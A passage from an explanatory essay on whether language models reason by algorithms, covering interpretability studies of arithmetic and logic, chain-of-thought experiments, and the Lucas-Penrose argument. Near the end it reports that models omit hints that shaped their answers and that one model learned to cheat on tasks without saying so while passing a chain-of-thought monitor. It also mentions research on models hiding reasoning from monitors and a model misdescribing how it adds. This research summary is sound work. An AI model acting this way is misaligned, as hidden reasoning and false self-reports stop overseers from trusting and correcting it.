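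Once they knew the method, they could trace its development during training by measuring how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did on the training pairs without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised the training pairs. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, its answers to those pairs depended increasingly on the five frequencies, while its performance on unseen pairs hardly changed. The training procedure's penalty on large weights then removed the memorised answers. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only at this stage, well after the method had formed.

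The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed is a counterexample to the argument that behaviour nobody programmed must be non-algorithmic. Nobody programmed it to use angles, and its ability appeared suddenly, yet a few lines of trigonometry describe its method. Those lines also predict what the network will do, which is what Krakauer and colleagues require of emergence. But the network is tiny and has a single task, and Nanda and colleagues say their analysis took a lot of manual work.

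*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating network trained to add numbers shown as pictures also groks and uses a similar method, combining periodic features through trigonometric identities.

### Addition in language models

A language model learns addition from ordinary text. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) tested three models with about 6 to 8 billion weights on adding two numbers from 0 to 99 without writing out any steps. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama3.1-8B 98 per cent.

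"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" reports that the models it studied represent a number with a straight line, with larger numbers further along it, and four dials that turn once every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The line and a dial together form a helix. To add 27 and 58, a model can add the two numbers' positions on each dial. On the dial for 10, 7 and 8 make 5, the last digit of the answer. On the dial for 2, the result is odd because 27 is odd and 58 is even. On the dial for 100, 27 and 58 make 85, but one unit is only 3.6 degrees, so the faster dials probably help to separate 85 from its neighbours.

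To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number and patched in activity for the right one. This raised the correct answer's score by up to 8.3 on average. Patching in only a nine-term helix raised it by 7.2, compared with 3.1 for a nine-term polynomial curve. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

They also traced the addition through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two numbers' helices to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer. The model got 80 per cent of the tested sums right with only 1 per cent of the neurons.

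Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the MLPs combine the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum, which is the central step in their account. They suspect that the MLPs use trigonometric identities. The sum's helix also had less effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models, and they suggest that the method they describe might be one of several that a model uses together.

In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku does addition. For 36 + 59, its researchers found two parallel paths. One estimated the approximate sum and the other worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one, which did not match the traced procedure. It had probably learned that explanation from text written by people.

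### Looking things up in two steps and following swaps

Anthropic's researchers used the same technique on questions that need two facts. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated internal features, or patterns of activity, that represent Texas, and these led to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model therefore used the intermediate fact to produce its answer, although that fact never appeared in the text. A model that had simply memorised a link between Dallas and Austin should not have responded this way.

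*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) identifies two procedures in models trained to follow a series of swaps, like those of the five cups. In the first, each layer combines neighbouring stretches of the list of swaps, as in the pairing method that theorists had described. For example, a model might be given four swaps, of positions 1 and 2, 2 and 5, 1 and 3, then 3 and 5. The first two swaps turn ABCDE into BECDA, and the last two turn any row PQRST into RQTSP. Applying that second rearrangement to BECDA gives CEADB.

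If a model follows this procedure, each position in the text has combined up to 2^l swaps after l layers. On a list of 64 swaps, a probe should therefore be able to read the arrangement at 8 positions after three layers, 32 after five, and all 64 after six. If the model instead handled one swap per layer, each layer would add only one position.

In the second procedure, the model first uses the odd-or-even shortcut to rule out half of the possible arrangements, then combines stretches to find the right one among the rest. Models that learned the first procedure tended to handle longer lists better. Both are compact methods that nobody wrote into the weights, and models with similar scores on short lists could be using either one.

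### A bag of rules of thumb

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) reaches a different conclusion about addition. It argues that models use a large collection of heuristics, or rules of thumb, rather than memorising sums or following a single general method. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose their three models to match this study and cite it as a rival account.

Nikankin and colleagues used interventions to find a circuit for arithmetic and then examined its individual neurons. Many follow a simple rule, raising the scores of certain answers when the numbers fit a simple pattern. One neuron in layer 30, for example, favours answers such as "5", "05" and "005", and the researchers classified it as a detector for results between 4 and 6. They sorted the neurons into types and concluded that these rules, in no particular order, account for most of the models' accuracy on arithmetic.

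In an invented example, a model uses such rules to add 47 and 38. One neuron responds when the first number is in the forties and the second is in the thirties, and it makes answers from 70 to 88 more likely. Another responds to the last digits 7 and 8 and makes answers that end in 5 more likely. Only 75 and 85 are in that range and end in 5. A third neuron responds when the last digits add up to more than 9, and it makes the larger answer, 85, more likely. If the third neuron were missing or weak, the model might well answer 75.

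A patchwork like this could be more accurate on some sums than others. Kantamneni and Tegmark report that all three models they tested made more errors with larger numbers, even though no number had more than two digits. The school method would be equally reliable for 12 + 13 and 94 + 97. But uneven accuracy could fit either account, because dials that represent large numbers less precisely could cause the same errors.

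In the title of *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, "algorithms" means robust, general methods. A neuron still computes each heuristic by ordinary arithmetic, and the last layer adds up the neurons' effects on each possible answer. The finding is therefore evidence about how compact a model's method is, and it does not support the idea that the model does something uncomputable.

The two accounts may also overlap, since one describes individual neurons and the other describes the pattern they form together. A neuron that responds whenever the answer ends in 5 follows a rule of thumb, but it also responds at regular intervals of ten, like a position on Kantamneni and Tegmark's dial for 10. When they analysed GPT-J's most important neurons, they found waves with the same periods as the dials. If the pattern across neurons predicts the answers well, it may be a fairly short summary of a long list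 of rules.

### One task, several methods

A model may also use different methods for different examples of the same task. Most circuit studies average measurements over many examples and report a single circuit. Rai and colleagues tested whether this averaging could hide a mixture of methods.

One experiment mixed sums with questions about which object was in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuit for sums had a faithfulness of 0.92 on sums but −0.17 on boxes, while the circuit for boxes scored 0.60 on boxes and 0.12 on sums. A circuit found from the mixture scored 0.92 on sums and 0.70 on boxes. These scores alone would suggest a single mechanism for both tasks, but 98 per cent of the mixture circuit's connections were also in at least one of the separate circuits.

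Rai and colleagues then compared variants of the same task, such as active and passive versions of a sentence. Each variant's circuit also worked for the other in only 43 of 136 pairs. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits worked for both variants, and in 7 pairs neither did. The five arithmetic pairs did better than most, with circuits carrying over both ways in three pairs and one way in the other two. A good circuit for two-digit addition is therefore useful evidence about how the model does those sums, but perhaps little evidence about how it handles a word problem.

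### How common are short descriptions?

Dials and two-step lookups are encouraging examples, but researchers tend to choose tasks where they expect to find a method. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, asks how often programs in general have a much shorter description. He calls an algorithm for a program of size n succinct if the algorithm's size is at most f(n), where f(n)/n tends to zero as n grows. He states that the share of programs of size n with a succinct algorithm also tends to zero.

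Most long programs have no much shorter description, because there are far fewer short descriptions than long programs. There are 2^1000 possible programs of 1,000 bits, but fewer than 2^901 descriptions of 900 bits or less. If a fixed procedure turns each description into one program, fewer than one program in 10^29 can have a description that short.

Seiller applies this to neural networks and concludes that we should not expect a succinct algorithm for "generic" weights, meaning weights with no special structure. Such a network would be non-algorithmic only in the sense that it has no compact method. He accepts that one could call the full list of its weights an algorithm, but thinks this would tell people nothing useful.

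Training selects weights that do a task well, and the task often has structure, so trained weights are not generic. Seiller leaves open whether trained networks have succinct algorithms. His counting argument also depends on each description producing one particular program, whereas many different networks can follow the same method. The modular addition network has over 200,000 weights, and nobody could reconstruct them from the account of the dials. The account still predicts the network's answers, because much of the detail in the weights doesn't affect those answers.

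There is probably no short description of everything a language model does. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a model can match the true pattern of inputs and outputs exactly only if its complete description is at least as long as the shortest description of that pattern. Human text contains a huge number of facts that follow from no rule, such as the names of people's pets, so a model that predicted it perfectly would need a long description. Such a model could still use a short method for addition.

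### Logic and chains of thought

Recent studies have moved from arithmetic to reasoning. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from the Qwen3, Llama and Mistral families, with 7 to 14 billion weights. In a typical problem, A is true, B is false, and C means "not A or not B". The model has to say immediately whether C is true, which it is because B is false.

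Replacing the activity for one part of the prompt with an average, layer by layer, showed that the models processed the prompt in stages. The facts about A and B mattered most in early layers, the logical expression in middle layers and the question in late ones. Much of the information collected at the tokens that end each part. The stages kept the same order when the expression came before the facts, so their order does not simply follow the layout of the prompt. Some attention heads retrieved the truth values from earlier tokens, and on harder problems the models relied on the facts again in late layers.

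This is good evidence of an organised process, but it mainly shows where and when the models use each piece of information. It does not show the exact operation that combines "not" with "or". Chen and colleagues also analysed only the problems that a model got right both before and after they changed a fact. The Qwen3 models got both versions right for about three quarters of the problems when the facts came first, but Llama and Mistral did so for less than two fifths. Random guessing would succeed a quarter of the time, so some of Llama's and Mistral's successes may have been luck.

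Chen and colleagues left out written steps because a model rereads its own text, which might supply the organisation. They cite a 2024 study which found that written steps serve as anchor points for stages of the internal computation.

*How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary and chain-of-thought prompts in six models with 2 to 70 billion weights. It scored how closely the written answers followed a template in which the model takes some quantities, applies an operation, gets a new quantity and then states the answer. On GSM8K, prompts that led to closer imitation of the template also led to more correct answers, with correlations from 0.75 to 0.92. With chain-of-thought prompting, models also spread their probability over fewer possible next tokens.

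Yang and colleagues suggest that the template works by narrowing the model's choices. But some of the prompts came from unrelated tasks, such as questions about sport, and an unsuitable prompt could reduce both imitation and accuracy without one causing the other. Yang and colleagues also found that chain-of-thought prompts activated fewer neurons on tasks with open answers, such as GSM8K, and more neurons on tasks with a fixed set of options. These are differences in overall activity, so they do not identify a circuit.

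The strongest causal evidence about longer reasoning still comes from Venhoff and colleagues, who steered base models. They showed that intervening inside a model can trigger reasoning steps, but not how the model carries out those steps. Other researchers have altered the written steps and observed the effect on the answer, which tests the text more directly than the circuits behind it.

### How much remains unexplained

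Most of a frontier model's reasoning remains unexplained, though nobody can give a reliable percentage. That would require an agreed standard for a valid explanation, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) notes that researchers have no precise one. The paper also cites a proof that several algorithms can fit the same circuit and several circuits can fit the same algorithm.

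Next-token prediction as a whole is especially difficult to explain. Researchers who start with a candidate algorithm have to write one that covers all kinds of text, and those who start by searching for a circuit may find that it includes the entire model. Anthropic's researchers said in their 2025 study that their tracing gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, most of which were short.

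Sun and Toneva developed a test of whether two models use the same method, without needing to know what the method is. They first built 600 transformers that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some sorted the list and others counted, and all were right at least 96 per cent of the time. The test distinguished the methods by comparing the models' internal activity. It then indicated that language models with 160 million and 2.8 billion weights use the same method to work out who receives the drink in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". If this holds more widely, researchers could study small models and apply what they learn to larger ones.

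The task in that example takes one forward pass and has a one-word answer, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens on a single problem. Even a complete account of every forward pass would not explain what determines the model's approach or why it switches from one line of reasoning to another. The circuits found so far cover only small parts of that process.

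## What do experiments on the written steps show?

A model that writes "23 − 20 = 3, 3 + 6 = 9" has stated a method. Researchers can test whether the model follows that method, without looking at its weights. They can alter the steps and see whether the answer changes, set new problems that the same method should solve equally well, or introduce something that pushes the model toward a particular answer and check whether the steps mention it.

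A model that fails such a test isn't reliably following the method it states. An algorithm may still produce its answer, though some people conclude otherwise. For example, a program could look up 27 + 58 in a stored table, get 85, and then print an explanation about carrying the one. That program is an algorithm, even though its explanation is false and removing it wouldn't change the answer.

### Worked examples with invalid steps

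If models learn how to reason from the worked examples in a chain-of-thought prompt, examples with invalid reasoning should make them reason badly. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, using a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. In one of their worked examples, Leah had 32 chocolates, her sister had 42 and they ate 35, and the question is how many are left. The valid steps are 32 + 42 = 74 and 74 − 35 = 39. The invalid steps are 42 − 32 = 10 (how many more chocolates the sister had than Leah), 10 + 35 = 45 and 45 − 6 = 39, where the 6 has no basis in the problem.

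The researchers rewrote all the worked examples this way and tested the model on 800 GSM8K problems. They also tried valid steps in a shuffled order, and steps unrelated to the example's question.

| Worked examples in the prompt | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4 |
| Valid steps | 48.5 |
| Invalid steps | 39.5 |
| Steps in shuffled order | 23.1 |
| Steps unrelated to the question | 11.0 |

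The score with invalid steps is 81 per cent of the score with valid ones, and the gain over answers alone is about 73 per cent as large.

The model did not copy the examples' bad logic. When its final answer was right, its own steps were nearly always valid. It therefore seems to have learned from the examples to write ordered steps about the question, but to have drawn the logic from its earlier training. Yang and colleagues found a similar division in other models, which tended to take words for time and action from the worked examples but numbers from the new question. Newer models depended even less on valid examples. *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) reports that ChatGPT's and GPT-4's scores barely changed when the examples were invalid.

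Worked examples can still do harm. *From Harm to Help* (2025) reports that reasoning models often treat a new question as equivalent to an example with similar wording, and copy the example's intermediate steps or even its conclusion. In one case, a question about divisibility by 22 and the worked example both mentioned "digits 1–8", and the model used the example's rule of thumb for making two four-digit numbers nearly equal.

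These results are evidence against the idea that worked examples are a program that the model runs. They are weaker evidence about whether a model follows the steps it writes itself, because Wang and colleagues altered only the examples.

### Dots in place of steps

A more direct test replaces the steps with meaningless text of the same length. In 2023, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better on common tests with a row of dots before the answer than when they answered immediately. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that some transformers can benefit from the dots.

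One experiment used a problem called 3SUM, which asks whether a list contains three groups of digits that add up to zero in every position when only the last digit of each sum is kept. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three groups qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. A transformer with four layers and 34 million weights was tested on lists of 12 three-digit groups. It was right 66 per cent of the time when it answered immediately, which is close to guessing, and every time when dots came before the answer.

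Dots can help because the model does a full set of calculations at each one. In the method that Pfau and colleagues describe, the model uses each dot to test one pair of groups. One layer adds the pair, and the next checks whsome third group completes it. At the last token, the model checks whether it found a match at any dot. To test whether the dots held partial results, the researchers froze the earlier layers and retrained only the last attention layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98 per cent with about 60 per cent of them. This fits the method well, because the model had roughly twice as many dots as it needed to add each pair once.

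The transformer needed written examples to learn this use of dots. Half of its training examples had sums of pairs written out in place of the dots. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on dots alone, its accuracy stayed at about 71 per cent. It also almost never learned to use the dots when the steps in the written examples depended on earlier results.

Large models have since gained some of this ability without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found that adding dots or other filler raised DeepSeek V3's score on small systems of equations from 31 to 61 per cent and Kimi K2's from 18 to 36 per cent. The gains were smaller on some other tasks, and Qwen 3, a model of similar size, gained little or nothing.

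The researchers then looked for hidden steps by applying the model's final layer to its activity at each dot, which shows the token the activity favours. One type of question required a sum, such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon. The first number (74) typically appeared at early dots, the second (6) at later ones, and the sum (80) just before the answer. When the model got such questions wrong, both numbers were usually present but the sum was missing.

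They also copied the activity at the dots from one question into another. For example, the first question might ask for Mozart's age at death plus 93, and the second for the atomic number of tungsten plus 93. Copying the activity at 100 dots from the second question into the first raised the second question's answer from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible answers. The model gave that answer in 13 per cent of cases. The hidden values therefore influence the answer, though they probably aren't its only source.

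For these questions, the model looked up two facts and added them, though a person who saw only the question, some dots and the right answer might well conclude that it had used no procedure. The behaviour is non-algorithmic in the weak sense that nobody wrote a rule for doing this over a row of dots, but the finding is evidence that a compact method produces it.

Dots can't replace all written steps. Pfau and colleagues explain that a transformer with dots is still limited to the complexity class TC0, because the dots let it do more calculations in parallel but not more steps one after another. This fits He and colleagues' experiment with the five cups, where filler failed.

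### Search records from the wrong maze

Steps can also have content that is wrong for the problem. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, studied this with mazes, because a program can check every step. They used A*, a standard algorithm for finding a shortest route. A* repeatedly explores the square with the lowest value of

f = g + h

where g is the number of moves from the start and h is the number of rows plus columns still to go. The researchers had the algorithm write a record of each square it added to its list or finished with.

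In one experiment, researchers trained networks of about 380 million weights on 500,000 mazes, each with the record of an A* search through it and the correct route. For other networks, they shuffled the records so that each maze came with the record from a different maze. They did this for two kinds of maze, one with corridors and no loops and one with randomly placed walls. They also tested the networks on cave-like mazes absent from the training data.

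| Mazes in training | Records in training | Solved, same kind of maze (%) | Solved, caves (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors | None | 10.0 | 0.1 |
| Corridors | Correct | 79.9 | 0.0 |
| Corridors | From other mazes | 83.3 | 11.7 |
| Random walls | Correct | 56.2 | 62.1 |
| Random walls | From other mazes | 89.1 | 95.4 |

Networks trained on the wrong records never wrote a valid record, but they solved more mazes in all four comparisons. They therefore didn't find the routes with the search described in the text. Irrelevant records may help as dots do, by letting the network do more calculations before it answers, but we can't confirm this from the scores alone. Consistency also seems to matter, since training on a mixture of correct and wrong records gave worse results than training on either kind alone.

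The networks trained on correct records followed A* better than the paper's conclusions might suggest. On corridor mazes, 97.7 per cent of their correct routes came with a completely valid record. In a separate experiment with longer searches than those in training, this share fell to 52 per cent, which Valmeekam and colleagues take as a sign that the network had learned the style of the algorithm but not its mechanism. Part of the fall could come from accumulated errors, because one wrong entry invalidates a whole record. A record of 4,250 tokens has about 850 entries, so an error rate of one in 1,300 entries would leave only about half of such records valid.

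The effect of reinforcement learning is harder to explain in this way. The network trained on random walls went from solving 56 per cent of mazes to solving 89 per cent, but the share of its solved mazes with valid records fell from 81 to 43 per cent. The reward depended on the route, so training did not favour preserving the search.

Valmeekam and colleagues say their results from a pre-trained Qwen model with 8 billion weights are largely consistent with the earlier results, but warn that they are harder to interpret because the model's training data is unknown. The maze experiments are strong evidence that written steps can be useful without describing the method behind an answer. They do not show what that method is or whether it is compact.

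### Likely and unlikely answers to the same cipher

A method such as long multiplication works the same way on all numbers. If a model follows the method it writes down, its accuracy shouldn't depend on whether the answer looks familiar. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) tested this with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 4, "cat" becomes "gex".

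GPT-4 had to decode seven-letter words, writing one decoded letter per line and then the whole word. Some hidden words were common, such as "mariner", and others were nonsense, such as "xcbrouw". The table gives counts out of 100 words of each kind. "Steps right" means the letters on the separate lines spelled the hidden word.

| Shift and hidden words | Steps right, answer right | Steps right, answer wrong | Steps wrong, answer right | Both wrong |
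|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, common | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| 4, nonsense | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| 13, common | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| 13, nonsense | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

With a shift of 13, GPT-4 got 70 common words right but only 26 nonsense words. In 55 of the 70 correct answers, the letters it wrote in its steps did not spell the word it gave. With nonsense words and a shift of 4, it wrote the right letters 21 times but gave a wrong final answer in 14 of those cases. Prabhakar and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to produce probable text. For example, if the letters in the steps spell "staz", the model may answer "stay".

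An ordinary spelling corrector does the same. Suppose it assumes that one letter in ten is wrong, with all 25 wrong letters equally likely, and that "stay" is 1,000 times as common as "staz". The probability of a typed "z" is then 0.1/25 = 0.004 if the writer meant "y" and 0.9 if the writer meant "z". Judged by that letter alone, "staz" is 225 times as likely as "stay". But because "stay" is 1,000 times as common, it is about four times as likely overall, so the corrector's algorithm makes it replace the typed "z" with a "y".

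GPT-4 also did unusually well with a shift of 13, although this is the hardest shift for a model that can count forwards or backwards. People on internet forums often use it to hide spoilers, so the training text probably contained many examples. When Prabhakar and colleagues replaced the letters with numbers and asked for the same calculation, GPT-4 was nearly perfect, so it could carry out the procedure but did not do so reliably with letters.

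A short formula reproduced the main trends in GPT-4's accuracy using the probability of the answer, how common the shift is in online text, and the number of places to count. This is some evidence that the model's behaviour can be foreseen, although the formula predicts how often the model will fail rather than what it will write. Random token selection doesn't explain the errors, because the researchers set the temperature to 0.

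The written letters did matter. When the researchers told GPT-4 to work out each letter but print an asterisk in its place, it did about as badly as with no steps. GPT-4 most plausibly combined the letters it wrote with other evidence, such as which words are common.

### New combinations of familiar steps

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, controlled both the training text and the test. They trained models from scratch on two operations on short strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet (APPLE becomes NCCYR), and the other moves the first letter to the end (APPLE becomes PPLEA). Each problem applied two operations in a row, and the model wrote the intermediate string before the answer.

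The models were always right on combinations they had seen in training. The researchers also trained models on three of the four possible pairs of operations and tested them on the fourth, the second operation applied twice. These models wrote the right intermediate string every time but got the final answer right in only 0.01 per cent of cases.

Another test produced the opposite result. Models trained to apply the two operations in one order and tested on the other always gave the right answer, but always after the wrong intermediate string. The answer was right because both orders give the same final string. For example, APPLE becomes CCYRN through either NCCYR or PPLEA. The models had apparently learned a pattern for the familiar order and used it even when the question required the other. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended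 to add or drop letters to get back to four.

Zhao and colleagues support their account with a theorem. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the amount of training data grows, it states that

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ

where B is the largest possible error and Δ measures how much the test problems differ from the training problems, from 0 to 1. This allows large errors on unfamiliar problems but does not predict them. For a combination that never appeared in training, Δ is 1, so the theorem permits any error up to the maximum. The evidence for the brittleness of these models therefore comes from the experiments.

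Zhao and colleagues also found that the models recovered quickly when examples of the missing combination made up only about 0.015 per cent of the data for further training. Other training can give broader results, as reinforcement learning did in Yuan and colleagues' experiment with string operations. Zhao and colleagues' models could get a perfect training score by learning three fixed patterns, so the training did not force them to learn the operations separately.

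The researchers saw similar trends when they further trained larger Llama and Qwen models on these artificial problems. They acknowledge, however, that ordinary language is richer and that nobody outside the companies knows what data most commercial models were trained on. Their results are good evidence that fluent steps can come from a narrow pattern. A program that handled three pairs of operations by fixed patterns would fail similarly on the fourth pair.

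Accuracy also fell when the researchers inserted, deleted or changed single tokens in the question. Sensitivity to wording can show that a model lacks a general method for the task, but ordinary software is often sensitive to small changes in its input too, such as a password checker that rejects a password if one character is wrong.

### Long puzzles with the method supplied

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave reasoning models the method, to address the objection that models fail such tests only because they have to find the method themselves. The researchers mostly studied Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and also tested OpenAI's o3-mini on some questions.

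One of their four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 discs need 31 moves and 10 discs need 1,023. The reasoning models did well with few discs but began to fail at around 8, and their accuracy then fell to nearly zero. As they approached that point, they wrote shorter chains of thought, although most had plenty of tokens left. When the researchers put the solution algorithm in the prompt, the models still failed at roughly the same number of discs.

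*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied that the experiment confused reasoning with the ability to type out a long answer. It argued, among other things, that models may stop early because they have some awareness of their output limits, and that the automatic marking did not account for some puzzles being impossible. Its main author credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing.

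The limits can explain only some of the failures. The Apple researchers allowed up to 64,000 tokens. If a model uses ten tokens per move, listing the moves for the Tower of Hanoi takes about 82,000 tokens with 13 discs, which exceeds the limit, but only about 2,550 with 8 discs. The objection about impossible puzzles applies to another of the four puzzles, in which pairs of people cross a river. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle can't be solved for six or more pairs. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, who can cross in 11 moves, and the Tower of Hanoi can always be solved.

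A small, constant error rate could produce the sudden collapse. A solver that gets each move right 99.5 per cent of the time will complete about 86 per cent of 5-disc puzzles, 28 per cent of 8-disc puzzles and 0.6 per cent of 10-disc puzzles. If the models fail because they make slips in carrying out the method, telling them the method would not help much. They had probably seen it in training anyway, because the puzzle is a standard programming exercise. However, a constant error rate doesn't explain everything. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 discs but went wrong before move 50 with 12, whereas a constant rate would put the first mistake at about the same point in both puzzles.

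Models can follow instructions much more reliably when each prompt asks for one small step, as Gemini 1.5 Pro did with Schuurmans and colleagues' universal machine. Ben Slama and Armetta (2026) report in *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* that training a model to write out each step can also significantly improve its ability to carry out algorithms and generalise. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights to write out every digit, carry and partial result of a multiplication. The models in the Apple study date from early 2025 or before, so the number of discs at which they failed is weak evidence of where newer models would fail.

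The Apple results show that the tested models could not reliably carry out a method given in the prompt. But the computer still carried out each forward pass as the weights required, even when the result was a wrong move. Failure at these puzzles also cannot be a sign of uncomputable behaviour, since a program of a few lines solves the Tower of Hanoi for any number of discs.

### Reasons that the steps leave out

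A model's written steps may be valid and still omit what determined its answer. Researchers test for this by asking the same question with and without a hint. If the model chooses B without the hint and A with it, the hint changed the answer. They then check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues planted such influences in the worked examples, for instance by making A the right option in every example. According to a summary by Brauer and colleagues, models wrote plausible chains of thought that did not mention the influence. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that when reasoning models used hints in the prompt, they often mentioned them less than 20 per cent of the time, though the share was much higher in some settings. Another team found signs that models made up reasons after the fact when answering comparison questions without any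 planted hint.

This is direct evidence against reading a chain of thought as a full account of how the model reached its answer, but it is not evidence that the answer had no algorithm behind it. The researchers could show that the explanations were incomplete only because changing one part of the input changed the output in the direction they expected. Claude 3.5 Haiku's inaccurate account of how it adds is a similar case.

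Training can make the omissions worse. Brauer and colleagues cite a study in which developers strongly rewarded a model for chains of thought that a monitoring program accepted. The model sometimes learned to cheat on its tasks without writing that it would do so.

Models can omit less from their written steps when a task requires those steps. Brauer and colleagues also cite research which found that, on such tasks, models struggle to hide their reasoning from a monitor without significant help. A model can write almost anything before an answer it could produce in one forward pass, but to follow five cups through a hundred swaps, it probably needs to write down where the cups are in some form it can read back.

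## If reasoning needs insight no algorithm has, what follows when a model reasons?

A clerk or a program can follow five cups through a hundred swaps, because the task takes care but no insight. Some philosophers and physicists have argued that mathematics is different, because seeing why a theorem is true is something no algorithm can do. Language models now write proofs that mathematicians had tried and failed to find. Anyone who accepts the argument about mathematics has to decide whether the models have this insight or whether the proofs didn't need it.

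### The argument from Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference exact enough that a program can check every proof. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to number the sentences and proofs of such a system, so that a sentence about numbers can also describe proofs. He could then construct a sentence G for a system F that amounts to "F has no proof of this sentence".

In *Minds, machines and Gödel* (1961), the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas used such sentences to argue that people are not machines. Spelled out, his argument goes like this:

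1. Suppose that F is strong enough for simple arithmetic and consistent, meaning that it never proves both a sentence and its opposite.
2. If F proved G, anyone could confirm by calculation that the proof exists. F can do such calculations, so it would also prove that G has a proof, which is the opposite of G.
3. A consistent F therefore has no proof of G.
4. That is what G states, so G is true.
5. A mathematician can follow these steps and see that G is true, but F cannot prove G, so the mathematician's mind is not F.

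Lucas held that every machine is a formal system in physical form, so the same steps would work against any machine. He concluded that "minds are essentially different from machines". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* explains that if he was right, the mind is not a computer, and nobody could build a machine with all of a human's cognitive abilities.

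The usual reply is that the steps show only that *if* F is consistent, G is true. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out that F can prove this conditional too. To establish G itself, which F cannot prove, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency.

It can be hard to know whether a system is consistent. The German logician Gottlob Frege thought he had found safe axioms for arithmetic until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them in 1902. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including its own Gödel sentence, so anyone who had "seen" that the Gödel sentence of Frege's system was true would have been wrong. Or if someone adds the denial of an unproved conjecture to the usual axioms of arithmetic, the new system is consistent only if the usual axioms can't prove the conjecture. A mathematician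 would have to settle that before seeing that the new system's Gödel sentence is true.

The system that matters most for Lucas's argument is the one, if it exists, that matches the mathematician's own reasoning. It might be as long as a language model's list of weights, and nobody could tell by reading it whether it was consistent. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf concluded in 1967 that Gödel's theorem does not rule out that a person is a machine but cannot find out which one.

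Turing had already made the related point in 1950 that a person may outdo one particular machine but not all machines at once, and that some other machine may outdo the person. A short program can turn F into a stronger system by adding the statement that F is consistent. This stronger system proves G, though it has a Gödel sentence of its own.

### Penrose's answer

The British physicist Roger Penrose, who defended the argument in two books, replied that mathematicians' mistakes are slips that they can recognise and correct. His claim concerns only what they accept by methods they regard as beyond doubt. He also devised a version in which nobody has to inspect F. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes a summary of it, which runs roughly as follows:

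1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all my powers of reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F.
3. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. F′ cannot prove that sentence. But I have just reached it using only my own reasoning and the assumption that I am F, which is all that F′ contains. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

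This version requires knowing that one's own reasoning is sound, rather than knowing that F is consistent. The philosopher David Chalmers objected in 1995 that such knowledge leads to a contradiction whether or not the person is a machine. Take the sentence "Anna will never accept this sentence by reasoning she regards as beyond doubt", and suppose Anna knows that everything she accepts in that way is true. Accepting the sentence would make it false, so she concludes that she never will. But that conclusion is the sentence itself, so she has now accepted it, and it is false. The contradiction arises without assuming that Anna is a machine, so the mistake may be in supposing that she has this knowledge rather than in the idea that a machine could match her.

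Penrose answered by limiting the claim to a narrow class of statements, such as "this calculation never stops". A sentence about what Anna will accept isn't in that class unless Anna is a machine, so this avoids the paradox. But he still has to assume that mathematicians know their firmest judgements of this kind are never wrong, which nobody has shown.

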